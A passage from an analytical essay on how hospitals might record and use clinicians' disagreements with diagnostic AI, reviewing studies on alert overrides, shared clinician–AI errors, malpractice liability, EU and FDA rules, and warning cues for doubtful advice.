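Hospitals have already found faults this way in simpler software. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) examined alerts at Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston. The alerts followed fixed rules and did not use AI. Staff who overrode an alert (dismissed it without following it) could type a comment. The comments were meant for audits, but a student researcher noticed by chance that some were angry.

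Of the 282 active rules, the team examined the 120 that had received at least ten comments. They checked a sample of 4,868 comments against patients' charts and the rules' logic. They found that 62 rules had fired at least once when they should not have, and another 13 did not account for important information in the chart. These 75 rules were more than a quarter of all active rules.

One rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which describes a damaged blood sample. A user had complained about an alert for a patient whose potassium was 4.3, which is normal. After the hospital corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week.

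When Aaron and colleagues ranked the rules by how often an alert drew a comment, the ranking identified faulty rules no better than chance. When they ranked them by the share of comments with irritated wording, 16 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with about 12 expected by chance. This suggests that a "disagree" button alone would be a poor way to find faults, because it records how often clinicians object but not what they write.

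AI diagnoses may be harder to check than alerts based on fixed rules, which make the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the notes or, as Lopez and colleagues found, with the clinician's opinion. Comments on alerts also mainly expose alerts that fired wrongly, not warnings that should have appeared but didn't.

### Many recorded reasons are empty

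The Boston comments were useful partly because staff had volunteered them. The reasons recorded elsewhere are often uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overridden drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff selected no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which only restates that the physician overrode the alert.

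Staff entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of the overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh". Some of the readable entries explained little, such as "allowed by doctor". If the chest-pain physician had to fill in a box before ordering the CT scan, she might also enter something that explained little or nothing.

Menus can also leave out the reason a hospital most needs to know, which is that the advice was wrong. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. They could select "other" or one of four specific reasons, such as "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" and "will review chart", but none of the four was that the advice was wrong. Some doctors made that objection in the 98 free-text comments,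 where doctors also wrote that a patient could not tolerate the drug or that another doctor was responsible.

A physician's recorded reason for disagreeing with an AI is of little use if nobody reads it. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found that many override reasons described the alert as inaccurate. Some deferred to another person, although other users often couldn't see the reasons. At Partners HealthCare, the team responsible for the alerts began to receive a daily email of all new comments, with the irritated ones highlighted. A hospital that adds a disagreement record to an AI tool needs a similar arrangement to make the extra typing useful.

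All these studies examined the reasons clinicians gave for overriding software that did not use AI, and that software usually interrupted them rather than answering a question they had asked. A physician who has asked an AI for a diagnosis may be more interested in explaining why it is wrong. She may also be less candid if she expects a lawyer to read her explanation.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

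Requiring physicians to give a reason only when they disagree with the AI makes it easier to agree. This matters most when a physician only slightly doubts the AI's advice, since one who is sure the AI has missed a torn aorta will write the reason anyway.

The best evidence that requiring a reason changes what clinicians do comes from antibiotic prescribing. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomized 47 practices with 248 clinicians to different combinations of three interventions. In one, called "accountable justification", software prompted clinicians for a written reason when they prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that might not need one, and placed that reason in the patient's record. If a clinician left the box empty, the software noted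 in the record that no justification was given.

Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in practices using accountable justification and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. After adjustment, the reduction was 7.0 percentage points greater with accountable justification (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). Because inappropriate prescribing also fell substantially in the control practices, a before-and-after comparison alone would have greatly exaggerated the effect.

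A small pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), found no such advantage. The rate fell by 8.0 points with accountable justification and by 8.6 points without any intervention. Those groups had only three and four clinicians, so the pilot is weak evidence about the method, and the larger trial deserves much more weight. The effect may depend on keeping the prompt in place. ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing rose after the interventions in the larger trial ended.

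This trial supports the case against requiring a reason only when physicians reject the AI, though it could also be cited in favour of disagreement records. Clinicians became less likely to do what they had to justify. That was desirable in the trial because the software prompted them for a reason when a prescription was probably unnecessary. If a hospital required a reason only for rejecting the AI, the same pressure could discourage rejection. This would raise the retention rate when the AI is right and lower the detection rate when it is wrong.

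In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) built this pressure into a computer simulation of psychologists using a diagnostic AI. Each simulated psychologist could confirm the AI's assessment, change it or defer the decision. The program turned an override into a confirmation if the simulated psychologist's inclination to override fell below a set threshold. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%. This result is not evidence about real psychologists, because the program was written to convert weak objections into acceptance. It does illustrate how a small obstacle could remove uncertain objections while leaving confident ones.

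### Who has to give reasons?

The asymmetry is also the subject of an ethical dispute. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" for AI that gives second opinions. If the AI agrees with the physician, she can proceed. If it disagrees, another physician should give an opinion. The rule reserves scarce human attention for visible disagreements. It also gives the physician a reason to defend her view when the AI contradicts her, as a colleague's dissent often does.

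Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand replied in *Agree to disagree* that the burden of proof should be the same whether a physician agrees or disagrees with the AI. Agreement can be mistaken too, so she should have reasons for her diagnosis in either case. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* (Cañas, 2022) describes accountability as being able to explain one's behaviour. On that definition, a physician who gives anti-clotting drugs because the AI agreed needs to explain that decision as much as she would if she withheld them.

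The symmetrical view is a more convincing account of what physicians owe their patients. Hospitals can't investigate every decision, and a dispute shows that at least one party is wrong. These are practical reasons to give disputes more attention, but they don't justify asking physicians only about disagreements, which makes rejecting the AI's advice more work than accepting it.

The form could require physicians to answer the same question whether they agree or disagree with the AI, such as "Which finding fits this diagnosis least?" That might prompt a physician who was about to click "agree" to recheck the blood pressures. But the question adds work to every routine case, and physicians may learn to answer "none".

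The hospital could instead make agreeing and disagreeing equally quick. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm AI advice before it enters the medical record, that disagreeing be easy, and that hospitals audit patterns of error. The paper is philosophical and does not test these recommendations experimentally. A hospital could apply them by making "agree" and "disagree" one click each and asking for reasons in a random sample of both. Reviewers could then compare the sampled cases with the patients' eventual diagnoses. Sampling agreements matters because the clinician and the AI will sometimes both be wrong.

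### When both are wrong

A prompt triggered by disagreement does not appear when there is a false confirmation, because the clinician and the AI share the mistake.

The melanoma study gives an idea of how common this is. 109 clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same lesions with an AI that explained its answers. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to*, a response to a commentary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, sorted the 1,508 judgements by who had been right. This is direct evidence about clinicians who received wrong AI advice, although they did not fill in a disagreement record.

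| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Judgements | Right after seeing AI | Wrong after seeing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 853 | 795 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 146 | 82 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 359 | 199 | 160 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 19 | 131 |

The AI was wrong in 296 cases, and the clinician's first answer was also wrong in 150 of them. Clinicians ended with the right answer in 101 of the 296, a detection rate of 34%. When the AI was right, they ended with the right answer 82% of the time. Shared mistakes account for about two-thirds of the AI errors that clinicians failed to correct.

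The clinicians had made the 131 remaining shared mistakes before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI did not necessarily cause them. The harm is that a second opinion failed to correct these mistakes and may have made the clinicians more certain. Some changes of mind were probably unrelated to the AI. Clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one 58 times even though the AI had agreed with their right answer, and people who judge a difficult image twice don't always give the same answer.

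Less accurate clinicians shared more of the AI's mistakes. Among the 20 least accurate, the clinician's first answer was wrong in 41 of the 65 cases the AI got wrong. Among the 15 who were more accurate than the AI, the first answer was wrong in 13 of 39 such cases. This is unsurprising when there are only two possible answers, but it means a prompt triggered by disagreement would protect the least accurate clinicians least.

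Shared mistakes also occur in tasks with more than two options. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomized simulation in which an AI generated diagnostic suggestions during consultations. The software showed the suggestions to some physicians and hid them from others. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%) if the suggestion was hidden and 29 of 51 (57%) if they could see it.

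The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (adjusted odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 5.19). The 40% is more informative because it suggests that many errors that look like deference to the AI would have happened without it, perhaps because the physician and the AI had the same incomplete information. A disagreement record would show "agree" whether the physician deferred to the AI or made the same error independently.

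### The pathology experiments

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tried to measure whether AI advice influences experts more when it matches their own mistake than when it contradicts them. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour.

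Each participant assessed 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an estimate from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half the images and made considerable errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

The researchers examined final estimates that were still more than five percentage points from the correct value. They first found that the further the AI's estimate was from the expert's original one, the further her final estimate was from the AI's (coefficient 0.61). But an expert who always moved 39% of the way toward the AI's estimate would always leave 61% of the original gap, whether or not the AI confirmed her opinion, so this result does not prove confirmation bias.

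Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to estimate how much weight the first estimate and the AI's estimate each had in the final answer. They did this separately for cases where the two estimates were within 15 points of each other and cases where they were further apart.

| Measure | AI close to first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates analysed | 78 | 139 |
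| Weight of expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight of AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one, and they felt more confident. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that AI can trigger confirmation bias by agreeing with a mistaken judgment. That is plausible, but their analysis supports it less strongly than their wording suggests.

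The first column includes only cases in which the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final answer were all wrong in the same direction. It therefore leaves out cases in which the expert's final answer avoided the shared error, which may make the AI look more influential than it was. The second column has no such rule about the AI, so it includes cases where the AI's advice was correct. When the AI's estimate is close to the expert's, their effects on the final answer are also hard to separate statistically. The higher confidence is easier to interpret, though it may partly reflect images that seemed easier.

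The confirmation bias coefficient fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen the bias. Reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Both results may reflect the same change, because hurried experts moved closer to the AI's estimate whatever it was. The researchers suggest that automation bias could be replacing confirmation bias.

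In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used the same data to study the opposite case, in which an expert was right at first but wrong advice from the AI led her to a wrong answer. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the threshold for one kind of genetic test. About 7% of all AI-assisted estimates were reversals of this kind. The share would be higher among only the estimates where the AI was wrong. A record of the final answer alone would show these reversals as agreement with the AI.

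Other studies also find that people rarely reconsider once an AI agrees with them. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong answer that the AI confirmed, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 members of the public changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when an AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Keeping an answer that a second source supports is usually reasonable, but it becomes dangerous when the user and the AI are likely to make the same mistake, and the user can't easily tell when that is.

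### Letting a second clinician decide

In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third radiologist or a panel settles disagreements in a step called arbitration. If an AI replaces one of the two readers, arbitration can also settle cases where its reading differs from the remaining radiologist's.

To expose the AI's errors, the software has to compare the AI's answer with one the clinician gave before seeing it. In the melanoma data, clinicians had independently disagreed with the AI in 146 of the 296 cases it got wrong, but in 64 of these they later switched to its wrong answer. Software that compared their first answers with the AI's could have sent all 146 cases to a second clinician. If it had recorded only objections made after clinicians read the advice, it would have missed those 64 and referred mainly cases that clinicians had already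 got right.

Arbitration on first answers would also have required another opinion in a third of cases, since the clinician and the AI disagreed in 505 of the 1,508 judgements. The AI was right in 359 of those disputes. A second clinician who usually sided with her colleague would have done more harm than good, and one who usually sided with the AI would have repeated many of its 146 mistakes. The second clinician would do best to assess the case before learning the two opinions, or at least without knowing which came from the AI.

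This would be harder to arrange in an emergency department than in a screening programme, because the man with chest pain needs a decision within minutes, while mammograms can wait for a panel. A referral rule could still work for him if it applied only to dangerous treatments and the second clinician was already in the department. It would help only if his physician had doubted that he was having a heart attack before the AI suggested it. Arbitration would never have reached the 150 melanoma cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong.

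### An AI that argues against the clinician

Software could catch some errors that the physician and the AI share by having the AI argue against the physician's diagnosis even when it agrees. If both diagnose a heart attack, for example, the software could ask the AI for the strongest case against that diagnosis. A good answer would be that a heart attack does not explain the difference between the patient's two arms. Everett and colleagues' table of disagreements would not reveal this problem, because it would list heart attack as a diagnosis that both had proposed.

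*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests asking the model to challenge the assumptions it is given, but only as a hypothesis for later research.

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions supported by language models and identified 17 recurring roles for the human and the model. It also tried different roles on real clinical cases and found that the role can change a model's answers, so a model told to object would plausibly produce different output from one told to advise. This finding does not show that clinicians would make better use of that output, and the paper notes that many proposals for new roles never test or compare them.

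An AI told to object will also object when the diagnosis is right, and language models can argue persuasively for almost anything. In the melanoma study, an AI that argued against every shared answer would have challenged 853 correct answers and 150 wrong ones. If its arguments had led clinicians to correct 45 of the wrong answers (30%), the benefit would have disappeared if they had also abandoned 45 of the correct ones (about 5%).

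## How do liability and regulation shape what clinicians record?

A doctor's written disagreement with an AI can become evidence in court. If the patient is harmed, the note helps the doctor by showing that she considered the AI's advice, but it also shows that she rejected it, which may not help her. In experiments, members of the public acting as jurors judged doctors more harshly for rejecting correct AI advice than for accepting wrong advice. This harsher judgment gives an unsure doctor a reason to agree with the AI, but there is little evidence on whether doctors respond this way.

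European and American rules on medical AI focus mostly on letting clinicians overrule the software. They don't require clinicians to record their reasons for doing so, although the organisation that represents US medical boards recommends it.

### Four outcomes for one patient

The AI's suggestion of a heart attack could be right or wrong, and the physician could accept or reject it.

| Physician's decision | AI wrong (torn aorta) | AI right (heart attack) |
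|---|---|---|
| Accepts and gives anti-clotting drugs | Surgery comes late and the drugs worsen the bleeding. The record shows "agree". | The patient gets the right treatment. The record shows "agree". |
| Rejects and orders a CT scan first | The scan finds the tear. The record explains how she caught the error. | The scan delays treatment and the heart suffers more damage. The record shows that she rejected correct advice, and why. |

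Patients rarely sue unless something has gone wrong, so courts would mostly see cases in which doctors accepted wrong advice or rejected correct advice. A physician who accepted wrong advice can argue, for example, that an ECG and the AI both indicated a heart attack and that she gave the usual treatment. The patient's lawyer can answer that the notes contained two different blood pressures, and that clicking "agree" doesn't show she considered them.

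If a clinician rejected correct advice, the record proves that the software gave her the right diagnosis. Her best defence is then the reason she wrote at the time. A note such as "BP differs by 30 between arms, ?dissection, CT first" documents a real warning sign and a sensible test, which a bare "disagree" does not.

Leaving the field blank may not keep the AI's advice out of court. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions permanently store AI findings with a patient's images. A lawyer could then show what the AI had found, and the radiologist would have no note written at the time explaining why she disagreed.

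### How mock jurors judge the decision

For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard dose five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

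The treatment harmed the patient in every version, so the AI was wrong when the doctor accepted its advice and right when he rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table gives the average ratings from both studies. The paper gives one of the German physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

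| Sample | Accepts standard dose | Rejects standard dose | Accepts nonstandard dose | Rejects nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

In all four samples, the doctor received the lowest rating when he rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, which meant departing from both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, the doctor received similar ratings in the later samples whether he accepted or rejected the advice, and in 2020 his rating was only slightly higher if he accepted it.

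The chest-pain physician could be in the position of the lowest-rated doctor. Anti-clotting drugs are the usual treatment for a heart attack with ST elevation, so if she withholds them and the patient does have a heart attack, she has gone against both the AI and the usual treatment. But an expert witness could testify that a CT scan is good practice when blood pressure differs between a patient's arms, and jurors might then think she had followed the standard of care. This defence would be much easier if her note mentioned the blood pressures.

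Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as evidence that the pattern has lasted. Its direction is the same, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice among US adults shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the difference may come from the samples or the wording of the question. In the later samples, even the lowest-rated doctor scored above the middle of the scale.

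Both studies were much simpler than a trial, since participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them, though what the two sides expect a jury to decide influences the settlement. Neither study varied whether the doctor had written down a reason for disagreeing with the AI, so they can't show how much such a record would help or hurt the doctor.

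### When a radiologist misses what the AI found

In another group of experiments, participants gave a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

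The radiologist missed the bleeding in every version of the case, but the mistake looked less excusable to participants when the AI had found the bleeding. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when it had found it.

Information about the AI's mistakes also affected whether participants sided with the patient. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, some participants were told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "normal" results that are wrong. Only a third of them sided with the patient. Bernstein thinks people often assume AI is always right and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn otherwise. Accurate hospital figures on an AI's errors could therefore help a doctor defend disagreeing with it.

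The same team then tested whether a radiologist's workflow affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. He either read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or read it before and after seeing the result and missed the bleed both times. Of the participants told about the single reading, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) of those told about the double reading.

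This is a legal argument for a commit-first workflow, even if the workflow doesn't help clinicians catch more errors, because the doctor's first opinion shows that he examined the scan for himself. But the radiologist in the second version also looked at the scan twice, so jurors may have rewarded the extra effort more than the order. AJMC (2026), the website of *The American Journal of Managed Care*, adds that nobody yet knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

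A stored first opinion could also count against a doctor who abandons it for the AI's wrong answer, as some clinicians did in the melanoma study. If the chest-pain physician entered "dissection" and then changed it to "heart attack" after reading the AI's answer, the record would show that she had the correct diagnosis first. The juror experiments did not test how people judge this kind of change.

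### Do doctors agree with the AI to protect themselves?

Defensive agreement means accepting an AI's advice partly because rejecting it would be harder to defend if the patient were harmed. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to lead to unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety for patients.

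Some legal advice also favours accepting AI recommendations. In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Alexander Stremitzer, a co-author of both chemotherapy studies, suggests that doctors accept an AI's standard advice unless they have a strong intuition that it is wrong. For nonstandard advice, he recommends that they use their judgement and accept it when in doubt. He says doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still reject its advice, because doing so could prevent harm.

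This incentive matters most when a physician has mild doubts about the AI's advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a court finds her liable in 40% of cases where she accepted wrong advice and 60% where she rejected correct advice, and that the two mistakes are equally harmful and equally likely to lead to a lawsuit. If she thinks there is a 55% chance that the AI is wrong, rejecting its advice is better for the patient. But accepting it gives her a 22% risk of liability (55% × 40%), while rejecting it gives her a 27% risk (45% × 60%). Accepting remains legally safer until she thinks the AI is at least 60% likely to be wrong. A burdensome disagreement form might discourage the same mild doubts.

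The juror experiments measured how the public assigns blame, so they cannot show whether doctors agree with AI to protect themselves from blame. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) is the closest randomized test with clinicians. Licensed physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise their answers when the advice differed. The analysis included 96 physicians, 24 in each of four groups.

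| What physicians learned about responsibility | Final diagnoses correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician alone is responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they alone were responsible had no clear effect on accuracy (difference 0.4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −8.9 to 9.8). These physicians agreed with the AI less often than those who shared responsibility or received reminders. There is therefore no sign that responsibility pushed them toward the AI, but the trial was a weak test of defensive agreement because nobody could sue them and, according to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the whole session took about ten minutes.

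The group that received reminders did best, and Liu and Wu suggest that such cues could reduce automation bias. That is possible, but these physicians also agreed with the AI more often than the control group did. As in Everett and colleagues' trial, the main results do not separate correct advice from wrong advice, so the higher scores may reflect deference to a model that was usually right. The software also moved straight to the next case when the physician and the AI agreed, so physicians had no second chance to correct a mistake they shared with the AI.

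An imaging experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a permanent record. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* cites research by Bernstein and colleagues in which faulty AI reduced readers' accuracy, especially when the final report showed the AI's results. Readers could have agreed with the AI to protect themselves, since a report that shows the AI's result also shows when a reader disagreed with it. The finding doesn't establish that fear of a lawsuit was the cause.

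Any such fear may fade with experience. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an interview study of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the AI at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. The study relied on radiologists' own accounts and did not count how often they accepted wrong advice.

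### A right to override the AI

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot that a physician opens on her own phone may fall outside both groups.

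For the chest-pain tool, Article 14 would require that the physician be able to reject "heart attack" and order the CT scan, but it would not require her to explain the rejection. Other articles require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and hospitals must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A log might show when the AI gave its answer, but the Act does not require it to include the physician's reasoning.

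In the United States, federal law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG tracing. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. FDA guidance recommends that developers explain the software's inputs, logic and limitations in plain language.

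This condition requires that the clinician be able to make the check, but not that she make it or record it. Software that fails the condition can still reach the market, but the FDA may regulate it as a device. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also warned that automation bias is more likely when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has less time to consider other information. The chest-pain case involves this kind of urgent decision.

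The FDA's 2022 guidance favoured software that offers several options over software that gives one specific answer. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed this position for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. A patient with severe chest pain has several possible diagnoses, so the change would not obviously apply to a tool that names only a heart attack.

### Advice to write the reason down

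Professional guidance goes further than either law. In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, advised doctors to document their reasons when they depart from an AI's recommendation. Doctors who follow the AI's recommendation should also be ready to give a reason, but the advice to document applies to departures. The guidance is not law, though those boards may use it when they judge a doctor's conduct.

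The advice makes sense for a doctor who expects to have to defend rejecting an AI recommendation. But if a hospital's software required doctors to give a reason only when they disagreed, the extra work would add to the legal pressure to agree.

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on AI. The guidance deals mainly with the hospital's duties, such as monitoring AI tools, training staff and reporting safety problems confidentially. In an interview with AJMC, Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard also stressed careful documentation of AI use.

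Hospitals have their own legal reasons to want these records. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, people held hospitals more responsible for harmful events involving AI than for those involving only a physician, and were more likely to consider legal action. Their reactions were milder when the physician had worked interactively with the AI. A note of the physician's own reasoning could be evidence of this interaction, although the published summary does not mention testing written records.

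A hospital can also keep the clinical record of a disagreement separate from the safety report. The doctor needs to write a short clinical reason for the CT scan in the patient's chart, but can report the AI's repeated failure to consider blood pressures to the safety team. US federal law keeps some reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but it does not protect the medical record. Doctors may describe the AI's faults more candidly in a protected report if the hospital explains which text a court could read.

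## Can the prompt be reserved for cases where the AI is likely to be wrong?

If a hospital makes physicians reconsider every AI recommendation, they spend most of that effort on advice that was right. Software could instead prompt them only when something suggests the advice is wrong. This would avoid many interruptions, but the software would have to recognise suspect advice, and physicians may check advice less carefully when no prompt appears.

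In a 2026 trial, physicians scored higher on written cases when they saw warnings about the AI's accuracy. In another experiment, clinicians missed more necessary treatments when an AI withheld its wrong predictions than when they had no AI. In Kenyan clinics, software that interrupted clinicians only for serious concerns reduced their errors, but a later trial found no clear benefit for patients. None of these studies tested prompts that appear only in selected cases and ask clinicians to list alternative diagnoses or record disagreement with the AI.

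### Fewer prompts, but some errors without one

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI gives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A prompt on every case would interrupt physicians 950 times when the advice was correct. Suppose instead that the prompt appears only when a trigger flags a recommendation, and that the trigger flags 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones. Physicians would then see 135 prompts, 40 of them about wrong advice, and would get no prompt for the other ten errors.

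If the AI improved and made only ten errors in 1,000, the same trigger would produce 107 prompts, only eight of them about wrong advice. As an AI gets better, a larger share of prompts is unnecessary, even with a good trigger.

AI errors that appear without a prompt could become harder to catch than before, because a physician who has learned that the software flags doubtful advice may assume that unflagged advice is sound.

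### Four possible triggers

The table applies four triggers to the man with the torn aorta, whose AI tool suggests a heart attack.

| Trigger | When the prompt would appear | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The AI rates a heart attack as only slightly more likely than other causes | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement among models | A second model suggests dissection | Mistakes that the models share |
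| Conflict with the clinician's entry | The physician entered "dissection" before seeing the AI's answer | Mistakes that the physician and the AI share |
| High potential harm | The physician orders anti-clotting drugs | Mistakes in decisions that the hospital considers low-risk |

The first two triggers need no extra work from the physician. The third requires the physician to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and it cannot detect cases where the AI agrees with a wrong diagnosis. The fourth would work even if the physician and every model had missed the dissection, because it doesn't depend on the software detecting an error. But it would also fire for every patient who really is having a heart attack and needs the drugs quickly.

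A hospital could combine triggers, for example by requiring a ten-second check of the main danger signs before any anti-clotting drug, and a fuller explanation only if a second model also disagrees.

### A warning score from three models

Suppose the AI suggests a heart attack, and the software then has three other models rate from 0 to 100 how likely that suggestion is to be right. It averages the ratings and shows a green light for 80 or more, yellow for 50 to 79 and red below 50. These figures are invented.

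| Situation | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, so the advice is right | 95 | 90 | 85 | 90 | Green |
| Dissection, and all three models notice the blood pressures | 30 | 20 | 25 | 25 | Red |
| Dissection, and only model C notices them | 90 | 85 | 20 | 65 | Yellow |
| Dissection, and no model notices them | 92 | 90 | 88 | 90 | Green |

In the third situation, averaging weakens a useful warning, because the higher ratings from the two models that didn't account for the blood pressures outweigh the low rating from the one that did. The software could use the lowest rating instead, which would turn the light red. But then one model that tends to give low ratings could set off a warning about good advice.

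In the last situation, the physician sees the same green light she would see for a real heart attack. How often this happens depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently. If each model misses 20% of errors independently of the others, all three miss the same error only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same errors, all three miss 20% of them together, and the second and third models add nothing. Real models probably fall in between, since they learn from similar texts and would all read the same triage note.

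### A trial of warning cues

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning of this kind in a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The same group had earlier found that wrong advice lowered the scores of physicians trained to use AI by 14 points.

The new trial randomized 72 AI-trained physicians. Each evaluated six written cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone, and the other group also saw two cues:

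- A notice reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard test), to give physicians a realistic idea of how far to trust it.
- A numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light appeared with each case. Both came from the average of three language models from different families.

Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is direct evidence that warnings can help clinicians who receive wrong AI advice, although the interval includes benefits too small to matter much.

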